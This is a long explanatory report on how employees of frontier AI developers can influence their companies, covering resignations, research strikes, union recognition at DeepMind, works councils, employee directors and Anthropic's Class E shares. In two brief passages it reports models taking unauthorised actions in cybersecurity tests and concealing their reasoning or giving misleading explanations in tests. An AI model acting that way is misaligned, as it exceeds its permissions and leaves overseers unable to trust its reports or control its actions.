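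She also spoke to the BBC, although her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Google replied that it reviewed public-sector contracts through a consistent process, gave staff safe channels for raising concerns and prohibited retaliation. Liguori said that colleagues were afraid to speak, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had left earlier that month for similar reasons. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. Google announced no changes to the contracts in response.

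### Coxon and Congress

Jacob Coxon's resignation had far more effect outside his company. Coxon researched pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of text, images and code. He worked first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role before leaving. On 8 September 2026 he resigned, gave up his equity and accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives".

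Giving up equity made it harder to dismiss Coxon as self-interested. Some people still working at Anthropic also supported him. Evan Hubinger, an alignment scientist, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reported that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google announced their own resignations within two days.

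Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, with proposals that included a compulsory "kill switch", a pause on advanced AI and a new select committee. But Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found little urgency among the leaders who decide what comes to a vote. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The House also had only four working days left before the November elections.

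Some of the legislation also predated Coxon. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were already writing an AI bill, and in July six House members had proposed compulsory security audits, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Coxon increased the pressure on lawmakers to finish this work. In late November Senator Brian Schatz was still complaining that Congress might leave the matter until the following year.

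New York City Council got further in one respect, because a former employee's complaint brought the companies before a body that could question them. On 5 October the council heard Coxon, with Turner appearing remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council's speaker warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council could also legislate, but only for one city.

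### Research strikes

Employees can also withhold their work without resigning. In May 2026 staff who supported the union campaign at DeepMind in Britain told the *Guardian* that they were considering "research strikes". In their description, quoted by Lovely, participants would avoid work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, but would continue making minor updates so that managers could not detect the strike.

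The idea relies on research being hard to supervise. Most experiments fail, and a manager cannot easily tell a researcher who has run out of ideas from one who is withholding a good one. If the strikers included the people whose ideas matter most, a small group could slow a model's development while everyone appeared to be working.

Secrecy also weakens the strike. Managers who don't know about it will not connect a disappointing quarter with a demand, so the organisers would have to announce it and conceal only who was taking part. Google could then examine code contributions, computing use and performance reviews to identify participants. A striker with a poor review might lose a bonus or new shares even if nobody proved they had taken part.

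A hidden slowdown carries greater legal risks than an ordinary strike. British law protects strikers from dismissal only if their union has balloted members and given the employer notice, and if the dispute is mainly about employment matters such as pay and conditions. A hidden slowdown over a military contract could meet none of these conditions. US labour law generally does not protect employees who stay at work but deliberately slow down.

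The organisers' rule would also be hard to apply. A change that stops Gemini from helping with a cyberattack improves a core product, and a better method of testing Gemini might too. Strikers would have to decide which improvements to withhold, and nobody outside the group could review their choices.

### What automation does to leverage

All these methods depend on the company needing its staff. Lovely argues that this need may soon shrink. AI researchers are trying to build systems that can do AI research, and if they succeed, companies could replace their scarcest and most expensive workers with computer chips. He concludes that staff should use their leverage while they have it. In May 2026, he expected full automation to arrive later than the end of that year, the date some people in the industry were predicting.

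Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had said by April that their most powerful coding models were building themselves. By November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI can therefore do some research at the highest level. But these examples do not show how much of a developer's work, such as deciding which experiments deserve a large share of the company's computers, still depends on people.

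Automation may give some employees more leverage. Suppose 100 researchers train a model and ten refuse to work. The other 90 can probably cover for them. If ten people direct AI agents that do everything else, two refusals might deprive the company of a fifth of its human judgement. A group of ten can also agree on a demand much more easily than a group of 100. Pichai's efforts to keep Dean are consistent with this. Google was still trying hard to retain a few senior people in August 2026, months after the coding models had taken over much of the routine work.

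If AI takes over most of the research, the few researchers a company still needs will be the ones it can most easily afford to satisfy. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and share awards, along with their staff's, and they stayed. The remaining researchers will probably hold a lot of equity and work closely with executives, so they may have more power than their predecessors but less reason to use it against management. Everyone else, including the contractors who rate a model's answers, would lose the little leverage they have. The remaining researchers would keep their advantage only until AI could direct the research too.

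The letter of July 2026 was partly an attempt to act before then. In it, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to such concerns. The letter's effect is uncertain because the companies also needed to investigate unauthorised actions their models had taken during cybersecurity tests. Both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

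### Opinion without power

In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, some of whom described tests in which models concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first and had become "out of touch" with the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

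These people probably knew more about the models than anyone outside the companies, but they had no way to make decisions based on what they knew. They also disagreed about what to ask for. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted all training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use, which would not satisfy those who thought the company should not train them at all.

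OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Managers may well have listened to staff before deciding on the delay, but they chose its length, and employees who thought it too short had nobody to appeal to.

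IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. Most had good reason to stay anonymous, but anonymous sources cannot answer follow-up questions in public, and two dozen of them cannot show how many of their colleagues want training to stop.

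## Unions and works councils

A union can show how many employees support a demand, and its officials can present the demand to managers without naming them. Managers can ignore those officials unless the company recognises the union, which means accepting it as the negotiator for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. In some countries, the law can force a company to recognise a union. A works council has its legal rights even if no employee belongs to a union.

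Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to win the first union recognition at a frontier developer.

### The campaign at DeepMind

The two unions involved, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, had already campaigned together across Google's British business. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* traces that effort to the mass layoffs of 2023 and to complaints about reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures, but the DeepMind campaign began in February 2025 in response to Alphabet dropping its weapons pledge. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) quotes a DeepMind developer who said managers had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures and questions at company meetings got "non-answers".

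In early May 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind voted 98 percent in favour of seeking recognition. Only union members voted, and the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) does not give the number of voters, so the result is little guide to support in the office as a whole. Google responded that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was true of the general staff, as Nolan (2026) confirmed in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

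The CWU then wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, and asked the company to recognise both unions for about 1,000 staff at DeepMind's London office. Google had ten working days to reply. On 19 May it refused voluntary recognition but offered to meet through Acas, the public service that helps employers and unions settle disputes. This gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend, according to *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026).

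The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left them to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had listened to the union's supporters and opponents and acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

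Reports differ on how close a ballot is. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December of an "upcoming" election covering 1,200 employees. Bot Mutiny says only that staff expect a ballot in the coming months. The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) has to accept the application and settle who belongs to the bargaining unit before ordering a ballot, and neither report mentions a decision on either point. The CAC's *CAC Outcome* (2025) names Google UK and both unions, but it dates from November 2025 and concerns an earlier application.

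### Recognition under British law

Parliament made recognition easier in the Employment Rights Act 2025. The main changes took effect on 6 April 2026, a month before the DeepMind request. An application now goes through four stages.

1. The union asks the employer for recognition. If the employer refuses or talks fail, the union can apply to the CAC.
2. The CAC has ten working days, which it can extend, to decide whether to accept the application. At least 10 percent of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit must belong to the union.
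3. The employer and the union try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the CAC decides.
4. If most of the unit's workers are union members, the CAC can grant recognition without a vote. Otherwise it orders a secret ballot, and a simple majority of the votes cast is enough.

As *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains, a union used to need evidence, such as a petition, that most of the unit was likely to support recognition. It also needed the votes of at least 40 percent of the unit, or 480 votes in a unit of 1,200. Now it needs only a majority of the votes cast, so if 300 people vote, 151 are enough. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they hoped more than half the office would vote. The law doesn't require this, but a union that won with 151 votes would struggle to persuade managers that a strike would be well supported.

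A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* shows that the membership test remains in place for now. In a unit of 1,200, the unions need 120 members, or 10 percent. Ministers can lower the threshold to as little as 2 percent, or 24 people, according to *Trade Union Recognition*, a guide by Thompsons, a law firm that represents unions. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) records that the committee accepted most applications in the year to March 2026.

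The choice of bargaining unit could matter more than either threshold. Google has about 7,000 employees in Britain. If it persuaded the CAC that DeepMind's staff belonged in one unit with the rest, the unions would need 700 members and have to win over thousands of people who have never worked on an AI model. The CAC must consider whether a unit is compatible with effective management and whether it would leave the company with small, fragmented units. However, Google cannot dilute support by hiring, because people who join after the CAC receives the application neither vote nor count towards the size of the unit.

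A rival union could also complicate an application for recognition. The new Act lets unions ask for access to workplaces, and the CAC can impose terms if the employer refuses. An access agreement can last up to two years and provide for weekly meetings with staff (Covington, *UK Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026). Ten days before the DeepMind application, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including the one at King's Cross. Access does not let Prospect bargain for anyone. But if Google had recognised Prospect for even some of the staff covered by the other unions' application, the CAC could not have accepted that application, under the rule described in Thompsons' *Statutory right to union recognition (Section 1 and Schedule 1)*.

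The process can take more than a year. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge on 15 May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee declared on 1 June 2026 that the union was not entitled to it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). The DeepMind application falls under the simpler rules, so it may move faster. A union that loses a ballot generally cannot apply again for the same bargaining unit for three years.

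If the unions win, they and Google will have to agree on how to negotiate. If they don't, the CAC can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce. The courts can make Google attend the meetings but cannot make it accept what the unions propose.

### What the unions could bargain about

The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines collective bargaining, for the purpose of compulsory recognition, as negotiation over pay, hours and holidays, so even a unanimous ballot would not oblige Google to discuss its Pentagon contract. DeepMind's managers rely on this definition when they argue that staff cannot bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the definition also excludes business strategy and corporate governance.

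The staff's main demands are all outside it too. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, the return of the weapons pledge, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that staff could regain leverage through a seat in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, or even on Alphabet's board.

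Google's managers are right about what the law compels, but the same paragraph of the Act lets the two sides add any subject they agree on, before or after the CAC orders recognition. Google could, for example, promise to tell the unions about new military contracts before signing them, give them a seat on an ethics body, or let researchers leave a project without harming their performance reviews.

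Of these, the right to refuse looks easiest to win, because Google could still take the contract and might keep people who would otherwise resign. But the right suits a specialised product, such as software for a particular drone, much better than a general-purpose model. Hospitals and armies can use the same version of Gemini, so an engineer who objects to military use may find no part of it they can work on in good conscience. If hundreds of engineers claimed the right, Google could not both honour it and keep developing its main product.

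The right to refuse work would also be easier to enforce than a promise to consult an ethics body. British courts presume that a collective agreement is not a binding contract unless it is in writing and says it is binding. Individual terms can still become part of each employee's contract, and an employee could then sue if the employer broke a promise about refusing work. A promise to consult fits less naturally into an individual contract, so the unions would probably have to defend it by threatening to strike.

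Strike law gives staff another reason to make the same demand. Even with a ballot, a strike against a military contract would probably be unlawful, because it would not be mainly about employment. In 1977 BBC technicians threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid, and the Court of Appeal held in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. DeepMind's staff are asking for something very similar. They could not rely fully on this argument, because in *Universe Tankships* (1982) Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into an employment dispute merely by asking the employer to write its demand into contracts.

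British unions have tried before to influence what a military supplier makes. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace drew up a plan for about 150 other products, including medical and energy equipment, to save jobs and reduce the company's dependence on arms. Management refused to negotiate over it. Microsoft, by contrast, agreed with the Communications Workers of America (CWA) in 2023 to notify game testers at its subsidiary ZeniMax when AI might affect their jobs, and to negotiate over the effects if the union asked. That agreement covers how Microsoft uses AI on its own staff and leaves the company free to decide what AI to sell and to whom.

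### Works councils in Germany and France

German employees can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's consent on some subjects, including work schedules, overtime and technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation panel with a neutral chair decides. On other subjects, such as plans to introduce AI at work, the employer only has to inform and consult the council, which can call in an expert at the company's expense. In companies with more than 100 employees, the council also appoints an economic committee, which managers must inform about the company's finances, investments and production plans.

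A works council could not veto a model release or a military contract, because German law leaves decisions about products and customers to the company. The economic committee could ask about either decision if it would significantly affect employees, but managers may withhold details that would endanger business secrets. A research laboratory might claim that it needs no economic committee, because the Act exempts establishments that mainly serve scientific purposes.

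The council could still delay the release through its power over working time. If managers wanted testers to work through the weekend before the Monday release, they would need the council's consent to the overtime. The council could refuse until the testers had a more realistic schedule. But the dispute would be about the testers' hours, so the conciliation panel could overrule the council without considering whether the model was safe.

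German courts also interpret the council's rights over technology narrowly. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer could not see what employees did in those accounts, so it could not use them for monitoring and did not need the council's consent.

France relies more on consultation. Every company with at least 11 employees must hold elections for a social and economic committee (CSE in French), which gains more rights once the company has 50. Managers must then consult the committee regularly on the company's strategy, finances and employment policy, and before important decisions about how the company runs, including the introduction of new technology. The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it brings in an expert. It has a veto on only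 a few matters, such as individualised working hours.

Managers can reject the committee's opinion, but they have to wait for it before going ahead. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's trial of new AI tools because it had started before the consultation ended. A French developer would probably not have to consult its committee about each new model or customer. It would have a much weaker case for not consulting it about a decision to switch from office software to weapons, since that would change the company's strategy.

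A member of the French committee can also alert the employer to a serious risk to public health or the environment. The employer must examine the problem with that member and report what it will do. The wording suits a chemical factory better than a software company. A member could still argue that it covers a model able to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but the alert would not itself stop the model's release.

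| Decision | Recognised union in Britain | German works council | French committee | Certified union in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime before a release | Bargaining | Consent | Consultation on general arrangements | Bargaining |
| Software that monitors staff | Bargaining only if the employer agrees | Consent | Consultation | Usually bargaining |
| Large job cuts | Consultation | Consultation and, usually, a compensation plan | Consultation | Bargaining over the effects |
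| Releasing a model | Bargaining only if the employer agrees | Information, if it significantly affects staff | Consultation, if it changes the company's direction | Bargaining only if the employer agrees |
| Accepting a military contract | Bargaining only if the employer agrees | Information, if it significantly affects staff | Consultation on a change of strategy | Bargaining only if the employer agrees |

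Some AI developers fall under these laws. Mistral AI, with several hundred employees, is far above the French threshold. SAP, a German company that builds AI models for business data, has had a works council since 2006. At a staff meeting that year, about nine in ten voters opposed setting one up, but a few employees backed by the union IG Metall went to the labour court, and SAP held elections. German law lets a small minority start the process, whereas DeepMind's organisers have to win a majority before they have any rights.

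A committee at the European office of an American developer may also find that local managers did not make the decision it wants to question. European works councils are meant to help with this. Employees can ask for one at a company with at least 1,000 staff in the European Economic Area, including at least 150 in each of two countries. Management informs and consults the council on matters that affect more than one country, but the council has no veto. British staff no longer have a legal right to demand a new council, so DeepMind's London office could take part in one only if Google agreed.

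### Obstacles in American law

Most frontier developers employ most of their researchers in the United States. There, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer to bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment" with a union that has won a majority in a workplace election. This covers more subjects than the British list does.

The Supreme Court has nevertheless left most product decisions to management. In *First National Maintenance* (1981) it placed product type and design, along with advertising and finance, among the decisions that affect employment too indirectly to require bargaining. Releasing a model or selling it to the military would probably count as such a decision. A union could raise either subject, but under *Borg-Warner* (1958) it could not make agreement on everything else depend on it. The union would have a stronger claim to bargain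 over the consequences for staff, such as longer shifts or redundancies, and over a right to refuse certain work, which would be closer to an ordinary condition of employment.

Many influential employees could not join the bargaining unit. The Act excludes supervisors, including anyone with the authority to use their own judgement in hiring, disciplining or assigning work to other employees. The Supreme Court also excludes managers who make company policy. In *Yeshiva* (1980) it held that professors at a private university were managers because they largely decided what to teach, how to grade and whom to admit. A developer could make the same argument about researchers who set the direction of its work or decide whether a model has passed a safety test. As staff gain influence over those decisions, they risk losing the legal right to unionise. Directing AI agents would not make someone a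 supervisor, since the agents are not employees, but deciding what a large team of them should work on might look managerial.

An American developer cannot simply set up a works council as an alternative to a union. In the 1930s companies created unions they controlled to keep independent ones out, and Congress responded by banning employers from dominating or supporting a labour organisation. The ban covers any group in which employees deal with management over grievances, pay or working conditions. In *Electromation* (1992) the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the ban, applied it to committees that a company had created to discuss matters such as attendance and pay. Congress passed a bill to relax the ban in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it.

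Volkswagen ran into the ban at its factory in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The company was open to a German-style works council, but lawyers generally thought the factory would need an independent union first. In 2014 the workers voted 712 to 626 against joining the United Auto Workers, and the plan for a council lapsed.

The ban might not cover a committee that discussed only whether models were dangerous to the public, because such a committee might not count as a labour organisation. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001) the Board also allowed employee committees that made decisions themselves, because they were exercising management's authority rather than dealing with management. A developer could therefore lawfully let a staff committee decide whether to release a model, but could break the law by setting up the same committee to negotiate over testers' overtime.

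Few American technology workers have tested these rules. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7 percent of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10 percent of workers generally. Well-paid staff with equity have had little reason to join. A DeepMind employee told her that some people at Anthropic were becoming interested in organising, partly because they worried about how the company concentrated power.

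### The Alphabet Workers Union and Google's raters

More than 200 of Google's American staff avoided the law's limits by launching a union in January 2021 without asking for recognition. The Alphabet Workers Union is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and Fortune (2021) reported that it planned to address pay, the treatment of contractors and the kinds of work Google does. Formal recognition looked difficult because technology workers rarely sought it and unions won only about half of the elections in the information industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Why Google Workers Are Looking for That ‘Union’ Label* (2021).

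Because the union at Google isn't recognized, it can campaign on any issue, including military contracts, and can admit contractors as well as employees, but Google doesn't have to meet with it. The union has relied on publicity and legal complaints. Its clearest successes have been over low pay, where a modest concession can end embarrassing coverage.

The contractors who rate Google's search results and AI answers were among those who benefited. After a campaign by the union, raters at one supplier, RaterLabs, won a rise in January 2023 from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. In May 2023 one of them, Ed Stackhouse, wrote to the US Senate that raters had too little time to check answers from Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini, and that this could make the chatbot dangerous. Few of Google's own employees would have seen this weakness in the product's safety checks at first hand.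 Within weeks, RaterLabs dismissed him and five other raters. Its parent company, Appen, attributed the dismissals to business conditions.

*WIRED* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 raters who worked on Gemini and on the AI summaries in Google's search results. The layoffs came during a dispute over pay and working conditions, and *WIRED* reported that some raters believed the company was punishing them for organising. Documents suggested that GlobalLogic was also using raters' work to train a system that could replace them. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions.

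A common obstacle for contractors is that the company that can change their work is often not the one that employs them. US law sometimes treats both companies as joint employers. In April 2023 a team in Austin that worked on YouTube Music for the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to unionise. The National Labor Relations Board ordered Google to bargain as a joint employer, but Google refused and appealed. Cognizant laid the team off in February 2024, as its contract with Google was ending. A federal appeals court later held that the dispute was moot because the contract had expired, and the workers never negotiated with Google.

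### Data workers in Kenya

Workers are further removed from a developer when they are in a different country. From late 2021, employees of the outsourcing company Sama in Nairobi labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm to help OpenAI train a filter for its models. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Several workers described lasting psychological harm. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, so even a recognised union there would soon have had no OpenAI contract to bargain over.

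Organising in Nairobi was risky too. Daniel Motaung, who reviewed Facebook posts for Sama, lost his job in 2019 after trying to form a union there. He later sued both Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT for outsourcing companies voted to create the African Content Moderators Union. Because members had worked for several outsourcing companies, they could compare conditions and keep organising when one company lost a contract. But the vote did not oblige any employer to recognise the union, let alone an American company that buys the work.

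Some of the workers turned to parliament and the courts instead. In July 2023 former ChatGPT labellers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate how Sama and OpenAI had treated them. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear claims against Meta by Motaung and by 185 moderators who said they had lost their jobs for organising. Meta had argued that it was a foreign company and did not employ them. The ruling meant that Meta could no longer avoid the claims in Kenya simply because Sama had signed the employment contracts, but it did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

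## Employee directors and employee votes

An employee director sits on the company's board, sees the same papers as the other directors and has the same vote, whereas a union or works council negotiates with managers from outside the board. In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and the organisers demanded an employee representative on the board. Google stopped forcing harassment claims into private arbitration but did not add the director. In 2026 a DeepMind researcher also suggested an employee seat on Alphabet's board.

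### Board seats in Germany

Large German companies have two boards. The management board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints its members, monitors them and can dismiss them. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 staff, and half of it at companies with more than 2,000. Union nominees hold some of those seats.

Employee directors hold half the seats but have less than half the power. Electing a chair takes a two-thirds majority, and if nobody gets one, the shareholders' directors choose the chair on their own. If a vote and its repeat both end in a tie, the chair gets a second vote, so the shareholders' side wins whenever it stays united. Chairs use the extra vote sparingly because they have to work with the employee side afterwards. But in May 2024 the chair of ThyssenKrupp, a steel and engineering group, used it to approve the sale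 of a fifth of the steel business over the employee directors' opposition.

At a German developer with 3,000 employees, staff representatives hold six of the twelve seats on the supervisory board. The board cannot run the company, but it can require management to get its consent for certain kinds of decision. If the six wanted to delay the Monday release by a month, they would ask the board to require its consent for model releases. If all the shareholders' directors refused, the chair would break the tie against the employees. If one of them shared the testers' doubts and voted with the employees, the proposal would pass by seven votes to five. With only a third of the seats, the employees would need three such allies. Management could still ask the shareholders to overrule the board, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

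A minority on a board can do more with information than with votes. Any member of a German supervisory board can require management to report to the board, and can call a meeting if the chair refuses to. Delaware law lets any director examine a company's books and records for a purpose related to the director's role. One employee director at an American developer could therefore ask for the fourteen testers' full records instead of relying on a summary written by managers. But directors owe loyalty to the company, so an employee director could not simply share confidential findings with staff.

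According to loops, Anthropic's chief executive could break ties on the board before the company went public. This differs from the casting vote in Germany, which never belongs to one of the managers under review because nobody can sit on both the supervisory and management boards of the same company.

### Which AI developers have employee directors

Employee directors hold nine of the eighteen seats on SAP's supervisory board, but SAP mainly sells business software and does not train frontier models. Younger German companies may never have employee directors, because a start-up that adopts the EU's European company form before it passes 500 employees can usually keep employees off its board however large it grows. French law requires employee directors at many large corporations, but the rule does not cover Mistral's type of company.

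China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, applies to much smaller firms. A company with 300 or more employees must have an employee representative on its board of directors, unless it has a board of supervisors that includes employee representatives. Companies listed on the mainland had until 1 January 2026 to replace their supervisors with audit committees, which removed that alternative. iFlytek, a listed developer of speech and language models with more than 10,000 staff, therefore needs an employee director. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees in early 2025, too few for the rule to apply. Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, so the law applies only to its mainland subsidiaries.

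Employee directors in China may have little independence. The Communist Party leads the only national union federation the country permits, and company unions within that federation usually organise the directors' elections.

No American frontier developer reserves a board seat for a director elected by staff. Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 bill, the Accountable Capitalism Act, would have let employees choose at least 40 percent of the directors at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but Congress never voted on it.

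### Effects on investment, wages and productivity

Economists have mostly asked whether employee directors deter investors or raise wages. Companies with and without them differ in many other ways, so a simple comparison proves little. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining avoided this problem by using a change in German law. Until August 1994, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the old rule for existing ones. Two similar companies that incorporated a few months apart could therefore have permanently different boards.

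The three economists compared corporations on either side of the cutoff. To allow for other changes in those years, they subtracted the equivalent difference among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. The corporations with employee directors had more fixed capital, roughly 40 to 50 percent more on the central estimates, though with wide margins of error. A standard theory had predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim part of the return. The corporations with employee directors also outsourced less work. They did not pay higher wages than comparable firms, and their profitability did not clearly change.

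In 1991, Finland gave employees of firms with at least 150 staff a right to representation on the board or another management body. Their representatives filled about a fifth of the seats. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared firms above and below the threshold before and after the law. Productivity, capital per worker and firms' chances of survival rose slightly. Workers were no less likely to quit, which does not fit Hirschman's idea that people who gain a voice have less reason to leave. In interviews, participants described the arrangement as a way to share information, and few thought it had given workers much power.

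Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider literature in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found mostly zero or small positive effects. One of their explanations is that codetermination laws give workers little authority. Another is that countries with such laws already had plenty of informal consultation. If the second explanation is right, the effect could be larger in the United States, where managers consult workers less.

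These findings weaken the claim that employee directors would deprive an AI developer of investment, although the German estimates come from small companies that never needed billions of dollars. They also weaken the hope that employee directors would slow a developer down, because more capital at a frontier developer means more chips and larger models.

### Misconduct and Volkswagen

None of those studies counted frauds, accidents or illegal pollution, and the research that comes closest is weaker. Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols (2019) scored large German companies on the strength of their board-level codetermination and found that those with higher scores were more likely to have set targets for reducing emissions. Conny Overland and Niuosha Samani, in *The Sheep Watching the Shepherd*, linked employee directors at Swedish listed companies to better-quality earnings reports. Both studies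 are correlational, so employees may have gained more influence at companies that were already well run. A company can also set a target for reducing emissions and still cheat. In September 2015, a leading sustainability index ranked Volkswagen first among carmakers days before the emissions scandal broke.

Volkswagen's employees have more influence than German law normally provides. Their representatives fill ten of the twenty seats on its supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, which wants to protect local jobs, holds two of the shareholders' ten seats. A special law requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or relocating a factory, so the employee directors can block either by themselves.

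That September the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had such software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

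Some Volkswagen employees had known about the emissions-cheating software for years. The statement of facts that the company accepted with its plea describes engineers who objected to the software in 2006, and a manager who decided to continue and told them not to get caught. Prosecutors charged no employee director over the software. As far as anyone has established, the employee directors' failure was that they never found out about it. The objections came from a small group of engine specialists, who reported to the managers pushing for the software. Most of the employee directors came from the works council and the union IG Metall, whose members mainly worked in the factories.

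In *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2015), Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen argue that codetermination made Volkswagen's board a poor monitor of management because employee directors cared about jobs and pay, and managers could win their support by protecting both. Events in April 2015 fit this account. The board's chair, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to push out the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but the employee directors and the state of Lower Saxony backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. In 2007 and 2008, German courts convicted a former personnel director and a former head of the works council over a scheme in which managers bought employee representatives' goodwill with secret bonuses and pleasure trips at the company's expense.

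Shareholders' directors missed the software too, and companies without employee directors have had similar scandals. The American engine maker Cummins agreed in late 2023 to pay a $1.675 billion penalty over claims that it had fitted hundreds of thousands of pickup-truck engines with devices to defeat emissions tests. The Volkswagen case therefore does not establish that employee directors cause wrongdoing, or that they made it worse there. But its ten employee directors were no help to engineers who had no safe way to reach them. At an AI developer, a director elected by staff would need regular contact with the people who test models, without their managers present.

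### Anthropic's Class E shares

Anthropic has given employees some votes but no director. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust and the founders fill all seven board seats. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which has no claim on profits. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* described the stock in October as carrying votes on limited matters, and Financial Express found the same terms in the revised prospectus.

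In September, before Anthropic published its filing, Business Standard carried a report that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The terms Anthropic adopted are narrower. Employees do not break ties when the founders disagree, because the founders' share then follows the other shareholders' votes. Employees' votes matter in disputes about the trust's fourth director or about overruling the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E more vaguely as voting on "specified protections".

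As thezvi explains, Class E gives employees votes almost entirely in proportion to the number of shares they have pledged to charity, rather than one vote each. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If 300 early employees had pledged 100,000 shares each, 2,000 later ones had pledged 2,000 each, and the remaining 3,000 had pledged nothing, there would be 34 million votes, counting each pledged share as one vote.

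| Group | Employees | Share of staff | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early staff with large pledges | 300 | 6% | 30 million | 88% |
| Later staff with small pledges | 2,000 | 38% | 4 million | 12% |
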